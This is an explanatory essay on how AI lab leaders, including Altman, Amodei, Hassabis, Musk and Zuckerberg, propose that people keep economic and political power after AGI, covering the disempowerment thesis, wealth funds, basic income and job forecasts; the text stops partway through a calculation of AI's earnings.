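# How AI lab leaders say people will keep economic and political power after AGI

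## Why might people lose power once AI does most work, and what kinds of answer have lab leaders given?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis called it "probably only a few short years away". Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning AI that is more capable than top human experts in most fields, with many copies running at high speed.

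If AI did most of the work, most people would lose the wages they live on. They might also lose the bargaining power that comes from other people needing their work. Heads of AI companies have discussed this publicly for years. In 2021, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a fund that would pay every adult citizen. The leaders' answers differ a good deal, partly because some address the lost wages and others the lost bargaining power.

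### How work gives people power

Employers who need workers have to offer terms that workers will accept, because workers can quit, organise or strike, and employers lose money when they do. Companies also depend on ordinary people as customers, who mostly spend what they earned by working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts labour's share of US national income at around 60%, a figure that has held for over a century, and consumer spending at around 70% of GDP.

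Governments depend on people too. Most of their revenue comes from people who work, and those people have to pay more or less willingly, since no state can force every taxpayer every year. Governments also need officials to run the administration and soldiers to fight. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. States built schools because they wanted an educated workforce, and they had reason to extend political rights when they wanted a motivated army. Dictators escape some of this pressure, but they still need people to staff the secret police, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

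The research group Epoch AI makes a related argument about the Industrial Revolution. Factory owners had reasons to want literate workers living in cities, and these workers found it easier to organise a mass strike when the state denied them representation. On this account, democracy and the welfare state grew partly because elites profited from conditions that also strengthened everyone else.

Economic leverage is the power people have because they can withhold work, taxes or cooperation that others need. People also have other kinds of power, such as votes and legal rights. The worry about AGI is that votes and rights have always had economic leverage behind them, so nobody knows how well they would work without it.

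### The disempowerment thesis

The disempowerment thesis is the claim that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture even if AI systems do what they are told, because these institutions would no longer need people. Kulveit and colleagues, researchers at Charles University in Prague, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, made the best-known case for it.

In the economy, people lose power mainly through competition. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train, and employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules. Managers who keep people in charge of decisions lose business to managers who don't. Expectations speed up the shift, because young people who think AI will soon do a job have little reason to train for it, and employers then find fewer trained people to hire. Once workers no longer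 receive most of the income, households account for a smaller share of spending, and producers have less reason to make what households want.

Culture here includes beliefs and habits as well as art and media. So far, ideas have needed people to hold and spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful an ideology could become. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas would loosen that limit. People might enjoy more songs, stories and companionship than ever and still have less say in how their culture changes.

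Governments depend on their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and AI could weaken that dependence. If most tax revenue came from AI companies' profits, a government would lose little by neglecting its citizens' skills and health. If AI ran surveillance and autonomous weapons, rulers would no longer need to worry that the police might refuse to fire on a crowd, and they might break up protests before they formed. Elections could go on as before, but the winning politicians would turn to AI systems for advice on what to legislate and to draft the laws.

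Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it is enough for these systems to correct one another, as when a government taxes the few companies that AI enriches and shares out the money. Influence between the systems can be harmful as easily as helpful, and they point to the tobacco industry, which used its profits for decades to sway legislators and public attitudes. Correcting one system can also create a problem in another. Citizens now fund the government and can make trouble by withholding taxes. If the government instead taxed AI companies and sent everyone a payment, citizens would depend on the government for money, and it would gain the leverage they had. This problem bears on nearly every proposal the lab leaders have made.

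None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone. A company asks its AI to cut costs, a ministry asks for faster decisions, and a lonely person asks for companionship. Every request may be reasonable and every system may carry it out faithfully, yet people still become less necessary each time. The authors therefore think that making AI follow its designers' intentions, the aim of most technical safety research, would not be enough.

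No society has yet run without human labour, so the argument rests on history and incentives. Its most extreme conclusion, that humans could go extinct, requires many more steps than the claim that people would lose influence. It also assumes AI will keep improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanism behind such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption they share. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho examines a similar outcome, in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, meaning one that is unlikely but very bad, and thinks a superabundant world with unprecedented human freedom is also possible.

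### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparison with oil-rich countries. Economists use the term "rentier state" for a country whose government lives mainly on income from a natural resource rather than taxes. Such countries often suffer from a "resource curse", meaning that despite their wealth they do worse than countries with more varied economies at raising ordinary people's living standards. The usual explanation is that a government funded by taxes gets richer when its people become more productive, so spending on schools and roads pays for itself. Oil income doesn't depend on people's productivity, and a government that has it can keep power by sharing the money among the army and the leading families.

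Drago and Laine expect AI to put governments and companies everywhere in the position of an oil state. The owners of AI systems would earn income from them, and spending money on people would bring no return. An earlier essay by Drago, in *The Intelligence Curse*, quotes Laine's summary of the argument that AI that replaces labour gives society less reason to care about people and makes "existing powers more effective and entrenched". Drago and Laine mostly fear that a few powerful people will run the world for themselves, while Kulveit and colleagues think that even the powerful might end up handing decisions to machines.

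The oil comparison is imperfect. It may understate the risk from AI, because the ruler of an oil state still needs many loyal people to do jobs such as guarding the palace and collecting taxes, while a ruler with advanced AI might need very few. The comparison may also be too pessimistic. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can resist the resource curse if they are in place before the money arrives.

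### Being provided for and having power

The whole debate involves two separate questions. The first is whether people will be provided for, with enough income, goods and care to live well. The second is whether they will have power, meaning that they can still make companies and governments respond to them.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people stay rich, perhaps through shares or a universal basic income (UBI, a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work), but have less part in economic decisions. The economy grows and living standards may rise. If the government then halved a household's monthly payment, its members could not respond with a strike that costs somebody money, as they could today, because nobody would need their labour. They could still vote, sue or march, but they would have to hope that those in charge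 still cared about the result. Epoch AI describes the argument that UBI would depend on a "fragile equilibrium", in which the state goes on supporting citizens whose work has become nearly worthless and companies go on obeying the state.

People who can't meet their basic needs usually lack power too, so income matters for both, but it doesn't guarantee power. Economists who work on AGI have begun to treat power and income as separate questions. In slides on the Bank of England's website, the economist Korinek lists the distribution of "meaning & agency" as a concern alongside the distribution of income. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) of Google DeepMind assess how eleven policies would affect welfare and, under a separate heading, agency and democratic empowerment.

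### Five kinds of answer

What the lab leaders have proposed falls roughly into five kinds, and most of them favour more than one.

The simplest answer is income support, in which the government taxes those who gain most from AI and pays everyone else. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, a round-up for an organisation that promotes basic income, quotes Amodei's view that lasting job losses would probably call for long-term income support, possibly funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Ownership goes further by giving people assets that produce an income, usually through a public wealth fund, a publicly run pool of shares and other assets whose returns go to citizens. Anthropic's policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity-sharing as options if unemployment reaches unprecedented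 levels, though Anthropic says it is less certain about that case. According to Knight, Altman said in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough and that he favoured public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", a share of AI computing capacity for everyone.

That last idea overlaps with giving people access to AI, which they could use to earn, argue, organise or invent. Other leaders expect new kinds of work to replace the old. If they are right, people would keep much of their economic leverage, because somebody would still need their labour. The remaining answer is to have regulators, independent boards and laws restrain whoever controls the most advanced systems. These checks address power directly, but they don't provide people with an income.

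### Musk: abundance for everyone

Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX now has an AI division, gives the purest version of the income answer. After an AI summit at the White House in September 2026, he said the most likely result of advanced AI was an "age of abundance" with "universal high income" and better healthcare (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*). According to a Chinese report of the event, 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：AI不会让大家失业 反而实现全民高收入* (2026), universal basic income covers basic needs, while Musk expects AI and robots to raise output so far that everyone can live well above that level. He had also used the phrase "universal high income" in a 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister.

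Musk's statements about work are harder to reconcile. Knight quotes him as predicting that working will be "optional" within 20 years, and perhaps within 10. At the White House he said that jobs would evolve and that demand for human labour would stay strong during the transition. He compared the change to the disappearance of human calculators, who once filled whole buildings doing sums for banks that a laptop now does in moments. The two predictions are compatible if the first describes what follows the transition and the second describes the transition itself. But then the comparison with calculators applies only to the transition, because those clerks had other work to go to. High output also does not determine who receives the goods. The owners of the robots would hold them at first, and some political process would have to distribute them, so the question of who holds power would remain.

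### Zuckerberg: a superintelligence for each person

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objects to providing for people centrally. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, he wrote that others in the industry wanted to use superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) to automate all valuable work, after which "humanity will live on a dole of its output". He proposed instead to give each person a superintelligent assistant to use for their own ends.

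Zuckerberg developed this at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, where power is now the main subject. He writes that hoping for an absolute power to provide kindly for humanity has not gone well historically, and he wants a "balance of power" in which many people with capable AI keep one another and large institutions in check. For example, he argues that someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer would win lawsuits even when in the wrong, but that courts would be fairer than they are today if everybody had one. This assumes that courts would still answer to the people who come before them, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would last.

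Meta would offer free versions to billions of people, and those who wanted more computing power would bid for it in an auction. Zuckerberg also predicts "more employment over time rather than less", partly because he expects computing power always to be limited. If AI can invent enormously valuable things, he argues, it makes more sense to use it for that than to automate existing jobs, so people keep the jobs. This resembles the economic principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because their relative strengths differ. The argument gives a reason to expect that some work will remain for people, but it does not show what that work would pay.

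Zuckerberg concedes in the essay that an AI system that could improve itself might turn a fraction of the world's computing power into more effective intelligence than everyone else has combined. Giving people AI assistants would not offset that advantage. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improving AI and commit the large majority of it to people's own goals. This would work only as long as the companies kept their word. As a check on Meta itself, he says the company is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. He acknowledges that he still controls the company.

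### Hassabis: a standards body, and an open question

Hassabis has focused mostly on checks. His July 2026 essay proposes a US standards body for the most advanced models, with federal oversight, funding mostly from the industry, and independent technical experts on its board. He models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves under government supervision. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before being sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger warranted one. The tests would cover risks such as deception and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would restrain AI companies on safety grounds but do little for citizens whose work is no longer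 needed.

Hassabis asks what new economic models would "help everyone thrive in a post-scarcity world", and says that technologists cannot and should not settle the matter alone. Google DeepMind has since set up an institute to work on it. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported in September that the institute's subjects include how to give everyone a stake in growth from AI. A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, goes further than Hassabis and compares 24 policies across scenarios that run from mild disruption to an economy almost without human labour. It recommends starting from a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose earnings fall below a set level and reduces the payment as they earn more.

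## What has Sam Altman proposed, and how would it work?

Sam Altman's best-known plan would make every adult citizen a part-owner of the country's large companies. He published it in March 2021, twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021). Since then, he has changed his mind about what the public should receive and become much less specific about how much.

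### Cheap labour and cheap goods

Moore's law is the observation that the computing power a given sum buys has long doubled roughly every two years. Altman thought AI could make housing, food, education and most other things cheaper at a similar pace, because labour makes up so much of their cost. In his example, robots build a house on land the owner already has, using solar power and materials from the site, so it costs little more than renting the robots. The rent also falls once other robots make those robots.

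Cheap labour also means low wages. Altman wrote that "even more power will shift from labor to capital", and that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed. He expected people to still have jobs, but thought many of those jobs would produce little economic value as we think of it today, so income tax would be a poor way to share wealth. He wanted to tax companies and land because he expected them to hold most of the wealth.

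### The American Equity Fund

The American Equity Fund would collect two taxes every year. Companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, most easily by issuing new ones. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in dollars. Each year, the fund would then distribute dollars and company shares to every citizen over 18, who could spend them on anything.

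Altman preferred this to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore. He also thought people who own shares want companies to succeed. He borrowed his argument for taxing land from the nineteenth-century economist Henry George, who held that land gains value mostly from what other people build around it, so the public has a fair claim to part of the gain.

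Private companies with revenue above $1 billion could let the tax build up for a few years until they listed on a stock exchange, or eventually settle it in cash. Nobody could sell future distributions or borrow against them, since a person short of money might otherwise give up decades of income. The rates would start low and reach 2.5% only when GDP had grown by half since the law passed. That much growth took the US economy 13 years up to 2019, but Altman expected AI to make it much faster.

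He estimated the payout from 2021 values, when US companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double within ten years and that the tax would knock 15% off them:

($50 trillion + $30 trillion) × 2 × 0.85 × 0.025 = $3.4 trillion a year

That is $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. Altman gives about $13,500 and says it would buy much more than it does now because goods would be cheaper. The estimate leaves out any extra growth from AI, which makes it cautious, but it also counts every company, although the tax would apply only to large ones. About $8,500 of each person's $13,600 would be shares from the company tax, and about $5,100 would be cash from the land tax.

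### Would citizens control the companies?

Altman did not calculate how the tax would change who owns a company. If existing owners give up 2.5% of their stake each year, they keep 0.975ⁿ of the company after n years, which is about 78% after 10 years and half after about 27.

Citizens would gain control only if they kept their shares and the shares carried votes, and Altman's rules guarantee neither. His ban on sales covers only future distributions, so people could still sell shares they had already received. Anyone without a wage would probably have to sell, because $5,100 is very little to live on. The buyers would mostly be people who already had money. Technology companies often issue some shares with reduced voting rights or none, and Altman did not specify which kind the fund would get. Even with full voting rights, 250 million small shareholders would need a way to act together.

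Altman also suggested a constitutional amendment that would set the range within which the tax could move, to stop people from "consistently voting themselves more money". He was worried about growth, and thought the tax rate should stay well below companies' growth rate. A range with a floor might also protect citizens, because a later government could not simply abolish the payments. But if wages disappeared and the payments turned out to be too small, an ordinary majority could not raise them beyond what the tax ceiling allowed.

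### What a tax economist made of it

Early in 2022 Altman discussed the plan in a seminar with William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution. The research organisation GovAI published the transcript as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Gale loved the idea of making everybody an owner but worried that people would avoid a tax on only companies and land by moving money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. He thought a tax on everything would be hard to run, because officials would have to put a value every year on things that nobody trades.

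Altman replied that he had chosen companies and land because the largest fortunes would grow there. He didn't much mind if assets like yachts went untaxed, because they don't compound. He agreed that a wealth tax on individuals would be too hard to run, whereas companies have a share price. Another participant asked how the government would tax companies that moved abroad, since the essay had promised a "simple test" based on their American revenue. Altman pointed out that companies already report revenue by region. He hoped that countries would one day agree on a single rate, though he called this "probably a pipe dream". Gale was more optimistic, because the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American earnings.

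They also differed over whether shares are better than cash. Gale thought the choice would make little difference at first, though over ten or twenty years people might save more if they received shares. Altman thought shares would change how people felt. Someone who gets $3,000 in cash resents Jeff Bezos when Amazon's share price rises, he said, while someone who gets an Amazon share is pleased. This is a reason to expect owners to support the system, but it doesn't give them a way to change it. When a questioner asked why he preferred spreading ownership to giving citizens more control over decisions, Altman said both were needed. He suggested that the public help write a constitution for AI rather than vote on every use of it.

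Gale's advice mostly concerned a world where wages fall but don't disappear. He said "I don't know" about a world where labour income falls to zero. Altman told the audience to take his forecasts about technology seriously, but said his ideas on economics and policy were "probably bad" and that he was well out of his depth.

### From cash to computing power

Altman had meanwhile put $14 million into a trial of cash payments, according to Yahoo Finance's *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* (2026). The nonprofit OpenResearch ran the trial for three years with about 3,000 low-income Americans. It gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as a comparison group.

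The economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues published the employment results in July 2024. People who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others and were two percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work. Most still wanted to work. Yahoo Finance reports that many saw a job as essential to their independence, and that some used the money to study or retrain. One took a temporary pay cut for a job with better prospects. The trial is good evidence that $1,000 a month does not make people stop working. It is less informative about AGI, because the participants lived in an economy that still needed workers, and they could rely on wages again when the payments ended.

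In May 2024, two months before those results came out, Altman suggested on the All-In podcast that cash might be the wrong thing to give. He wondered whether the future would look "more like Universal Basic Compute than Universal Basic Income", with everybody getting a share of the computing capacity behind a future model, GPT-7 (Slashdot, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*). People could use their share, resell it or give it to somebody doing cancer research. The appeal is that "you own like part of the productivity" (Business Insider, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*).

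The slice would give people computing power to run a business or a campaign, which a cash payment doesn't provide directly. Most people might sell it, though, and the scheme would then become a basic income whose size depends on the price of computing. That price would be high only if computing stayed scarce. The slice would also be in a company's data centre, so the person holding the slice would depend on the company to keep it running and on a court to enforce the claim.

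### *The Gentle Singularity*

By June 2025 Altman was writing less about sharing money and more about spreading the technology. *The Gentle Singularity* proposes that researchers first solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. The next step is to make superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Users would have a lot of freedom within broad limits that society would have to decide.

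He concedes that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear, but expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. He argues that people have a lasting advantage over AI because they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. He says a medieval subsistence farmer would think many modern jobs were games, and that future jobs may look just as odd to people today.

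This may well be right about how people will spend their time, but it explains less well how they will keep economic leverage. At the 2022 seminar, Altman had said the jobs people do after AGI won't be "economically necessary" by today's standards. A strike by people in such jobs would disappoint their customers, but it would not stop the factories or cut off the government's revenue.

In the 2025 essay, Altman named no tax, fund or payment. In 2021 he had warned that most people would lose out unless the government acted, and had proposed specific tax rates. Now he wrote that the world would get rich so quickly that "we'll be able to seriously entertain new policy ideas", and that gradual changes would add up to a new social contract over a few decades. He was clearer than before that concentrated control of AI is itself a danger. But he did not explain how much concentration would be too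 much, or who would stop a company, possibly OpenAI itself, that exceeded the limit. Cheap access to AI does not solve this problem, because customers can use a service every day without having any influence over whoever runs it.

### OpenAI's industrial policy

Altman said in March 2026 that nobody knew what to do about AI's effect on the balance between labour and capital, according to *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026). On 6 April, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper listing possible responses. OpenAI staff wrote it, but Altman promoted it and compared its ideas to the New Deal.

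OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises the proposals, which again include taxes. The government would rely more on taxing capital as wages make up less of the economy. Fortune (2026) quotes suggestions for higher taxes on "capital gains at the top", on corporate income and on lasting profits from AI, and possibly "taxes related to automated labor". OpenAI gives no rates. A tax on automated labour would also face an objection Gale made in 2022 to Bill Gates's idea of a robot tax. Gale argued that nobody can say what counts as a robot, since a washing machine and Microsoft Windows both save labour.

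In the paper, OpenAI also proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to citizens, much as Alaska's Permanent Fund pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI companies would contribute part of the starting money. OpenAI leaves the amount and terms for the companies and policymakers to work out. The fund differs from the 2021 plan in two ways that matter for power. The 2021 plan would have legally required large companies to pay into the American Equity Fund every year, while contributions to the Public Wealth Fund may be voluntary. The earlier plan would also have given citizens their own shares, whereas the Public Wealth Fund would hold the assets and send people the returns, so any votes would belong to whoever managed it.

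Futurism objected that a fund like this would tie the public's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry, when the government could expand unemployment insurance instead. OpenAI proposes both a fund and expanded benefits. Its "adaptive safety nets" would automatically provide more cash, training and wage insurance once job disruption passed a set threshold. People would not have to win a new vote in Congress after losing their bargaining power, although a later Congress could repeal the rule.

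Under other proposals, employers would share the gains from AI with workers through higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours, including trials of a 32-hour, four-day week. A "right to AI" would treat affordable access as basic infrastructure. Some less publicised proposals bear more directly on power. OpenAI wants workers to have a formal say in how employers use AI, the public to have a structured role in designing AI systems, and the law to limit how governments use them. The legal limits address the fear, central to the disempowerment thesis, that a state with AI might no longer need its citizens' cooperation.

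### Cover for avoiding regulation?

Several critics doubted that OpenAI meant to pursue any of this. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that such large changes need a lot of political work and won't simply emerge. On that reading, Leicht argued, the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (quoted in Goldman 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). The writer Eryk Salvaggio called the paper a "policymercial" and noted that it appeared while OpenAI faced stronger competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public (Salvaggio 2026, *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*).

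The best evidence for the charge is that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns for policies the AI industry likes. The committee opposed Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI pointed out that OpenAI was now endorsing the sort of policy Bores had promoted. Calvin still thought the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones, and he liked its proposals for auditing advanced models and reporting incidents. Those proposals are forms of regulation, so it is hard to dismiss the whole paper as a way of avoiding regulation.

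OpenAI does not appear to have answered Leicht directly. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces the paper, calls OpenAI's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to improve or reject them through the democratic process. OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000, opened a workshop in Washington, and had received more than 400 responses by 9 June. This shows some interest in developing the ideas, but Leicht had asked the industry to commit more by putting its lobbying and political money behind them.

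### Public stakes in AI companies

In an interview on 30 April 2026, Altman told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that he no longer believed in basic income as strongly as he once had, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He said that in the next phase people would need a shared interest in the gains, which a public wealth fund could give them.

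Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had a much larger version of that idea, in which the public would own half of the biggest AI companies. In early June Altman asked to see him, and they talked about the plan for nearly an hour. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*, report that Altman supported giving the public a stake, but not 50%. Sanders wanted half so that the public would have power over the companies' decisions, and he also objected to the AI industry's election spending. Sanders's spokesperson said Altman made no commitment on either point.

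Sanders's bill, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, payable in stock to a sovereign wealth fund. The president would nominate the seven members of a commission from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions that harm the public. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and estimates that a 5% yearly dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

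Altman's 2021 tax would also have moved half of each large company out of its owners' hands, but over about 27 years. The two plans differ mainly in speed and in who votes. Sanders would give the public's votes to a commission at once, which solves the problem of 250 million scattered shareholders but makes citizens rely on seven appointees and the politicians who choose them.

The idea also appealed to Donald Trump, who spoke in June of "a partnership with the American public". In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company and wanted other American AI companies to do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* values the stake at more than $40 billion, describes the talks as "conceptual", and says the deal might need an act of Congress. If every company in Sanders's bill gave 5%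 instead of 50%, his dividend would fall to a little over $100 a year per person.

A stake that small would give the public hardly any control as a shareholder, and it could weaken the government's existing control as a regulator. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that officials deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model would have a financial interest in the outcome.

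## What does Dario Amodei say about jobs, wealth and democracy?

Dario Amodei has become more specific over time, whereas Altman began with precise tax rates and became vaguer. In 2024 Amodei admitted he had no clear idea how people would make a living once AI could do everything. By June 2026 Anthropic had published proposals for responding to specific levels of unemployment. Amodei also thinks democracy may weaken once the economy no longer needs most people, which is a central part of the disempowerment thesis.

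### Meaning and money in 2024

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good that powerful AI could do. Towards the end, he asks how people would find meaning and survive economically if AI did everything.

Amodei thinks meaning is the easier problem. He argues that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He enjoys swimming and video games, which produce no economic value, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. People could still spend years on a difficult project that an AI could do better, even if nobody paid them.

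He found the economic problem harder. He expected comparative advantage to protect workers at first and even raise their pay. If AI did 90% of a job, a worker could concentrate on the other 10% and get much more done. People would also keep an advantage in physical work for a significant time. In the long run, however, he expected AI to become so capable and cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense".

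Amodei suggested several replacements, including a large UBI, though he suspected it would be only a small part of the solution. Another was an economy of AI systems that would give people resources for whatever the systems judged worth rewarding, with that judgement ultimately derived from human values. He also mentioned Whuffie, the reputation-based currency in a Cory Doctorow novel, and the possibility that people would stay economically valuable in some way that economists haven't foreseen. He said he kept the discussion short because of "a lack of clear answers".

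An economy run by AI systems could make everyone rich, but people who disliked what they received would have no economic leverage to change it. Amodei's discussion of work assumes that liberal democracy has already spread and improved, so he does not ask there whether democracy could last if people lacked that leverage.

### The forecast about entry-level jobs

Amodei made his best-known prediction in May 2025, when he warned that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Some people thought he meant that AI was already displacing workers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, he agreed that it probably wasn't.

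The forecast runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so it is still unresolved. Amodei still described significant and lasting job loss as "a decent possibility" in a June 2026 essay released alongside Anthropic's policy proposals.

The overall unemployment rate is a poor test of the forecast. It covers workers of every age and occupation, and a law graduate who takes a job in a café doesn't count as unemployed. A better test would use hiring figures by age and occupation and separate the effects of AI from those of other causes, such as high interest rates. Amodei complains that governments lack detailed, frequent data on which firms are adopting AI. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people in different industries use the company's AI model, Claude, but it doesn't count lost jobs. Amodei's wording also makes the forecast harder to check. In the January essay he writes that AI could "displace"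 half of these jobs and later that it could disrupt them, which doesn't necessarily mean eliminating them.

### Why AI might differ from farm machinery

Amodei uses farming to show how workers normally recover from new technology. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago. Machines at first made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Even when machines did 90% of the work, farmers could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Once machines did almost everything, people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following this pattern, and he gives four reasons.

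The first is speed. In two years, AI went from barely being able to write a single line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. Amodei concedes that speed alone would make the transition more painful but would not prevent a recovery.

The second is breadth. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so a graduate who lost a job in one field could normally try another. AI could disrupt all three fields at once. Unlike the plough or the computer, it could also do many of the new jobs that would otherwise replace the old ones.

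He also expects AI to affect people according to their ability rather than their occupation. Anthropic's models went from mediocre to very strong at coding, and he sees the same progress beginning in other office work. If AI overtakes less able workers first, retraining may not help them, and he fears they could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". His clearest evidence comes from coding, so his prediction is less certain for other workers.

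The last reason is that AI companies quickly fix their systems' weaknesses. New machines usually leave some tasks for people, such as loading raw materials. But AI developers can collect examples of a weakness and train the next model on them. Many people thought AI image models would always draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, but that problem soon went away.

This last point undercuts Amodei's 2024 argument that workers would prosper by doing the 10% of a job that AI couldn't do. Workers can't rely on that 10% if developers keep teaching AI to do it. This point and the breadth of AI's abilities are also his main reasons to think job losses could last.

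### His replies to sceptics

Some economists think companies will take many years to adopt AI. Amodei agrees that some will, which is why he allowed up to five years for AI to disrupt entry-level jobs even though he thought powerful AI might arrive in one or two. But he expects start-ups either to help slow companies adopt AI or to take their customers. Jobs could then disappear because slow companies lose business to rivals with far fewer workers.

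Others expect people to move into physical work. In 2024 Amodei thought people would keep an advantage there for a significant time. By January 2026 he was less confident, because machines already do much physical work and powerful AI could speed up robot development.

Amodei is less sure about jobs where customers want a human being. Altman thinks people's interest in one another will keep creating work, but Amodei points out that many people already find it easier to discuss personal problems with an AI than with a therapist, and that his sister preferred Claude's bedside manner to her doctors' during a difficult pregnancy. These examples show that a human touch matters less in some jobs than people assume. They don't show how many jobs a human touch could protect, but Amodei argues that it would have to protect work for nearly everyone.

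The remaining objection is based on comparative advantage. Amodei accepts the principle but thinks it would offer little protection if AI were thousands of times more productive than people.

Suppose an AI can make 1,000 units of good A or 100 units of good B in an hour, while a person can make one unit of A or half a unit of B. The AI is better at both, but it gives up ten units of A for each unit of B it makes, while the person gives up only two. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in B.

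Now suppose an hour of AI costs $1. The AI can make a unit of A for a tenth of a cent and a unit of B for one cent, so nobody would pay a person more than that for either. The person could then earn at most a tenth of a cent an hour making A, or half a cent an hour making B. Although both wages are tiny, the person does better making B, because half a cent buys five units of A and the person could make only one in an hour.

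Anything AI makes would be cheap too, so the person could buy more than the same wage buys today. But half a cent would buy little land, and little of the energy that data centres also need. The trade might not happen, because a buyer who had to spend more than half a cent finding the worker and checking the work would use the AI instead. The wage also depends on how scarce AI is. If an hour of AI cost $10,000, the same person could earn up to $50 an hour, so Zuckerberg's prediction that computing power will always be limited matters a great deal.

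### Why democracy might depend on work

Amodei treats the concentration of economic power as a separate problem from unemployment and inequality. He fears that a small group could become so rich that it effectively controls government policy, while ordinary citizens lose their economic leverage. He writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped by the idea that the population as a whole is ..." to the economy. If that stops being true, he thinks democracy's implicit social contract may stop working.

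He worries that this is already starting to happen. Spending on data centres accounts for a substantial part of American economic growth, so the government and the big technology companies each have reasons to please the other. As signs of this, he cites the companies' reluctance to criticise the government and the government's opposition to regulating AI. This is evidence that AI companies have gained influence, but weaker evidence that citizens have lost their leverage, since Amodei himself says AI was probably not displacing workers yet.

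To show how far wealth could concentrate, Amodei starts with the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune came to about 2% of US GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei admits that comparing a fortune with a year's output is a rough measure.

He then estimates what AI could earn. He puts the value of all labour at about $60 trillion a year and imagines AI taking a quarter of the market at a fifth of the human price:

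$60 trillion × 0.25 × 0.20 = $3 trillion a year

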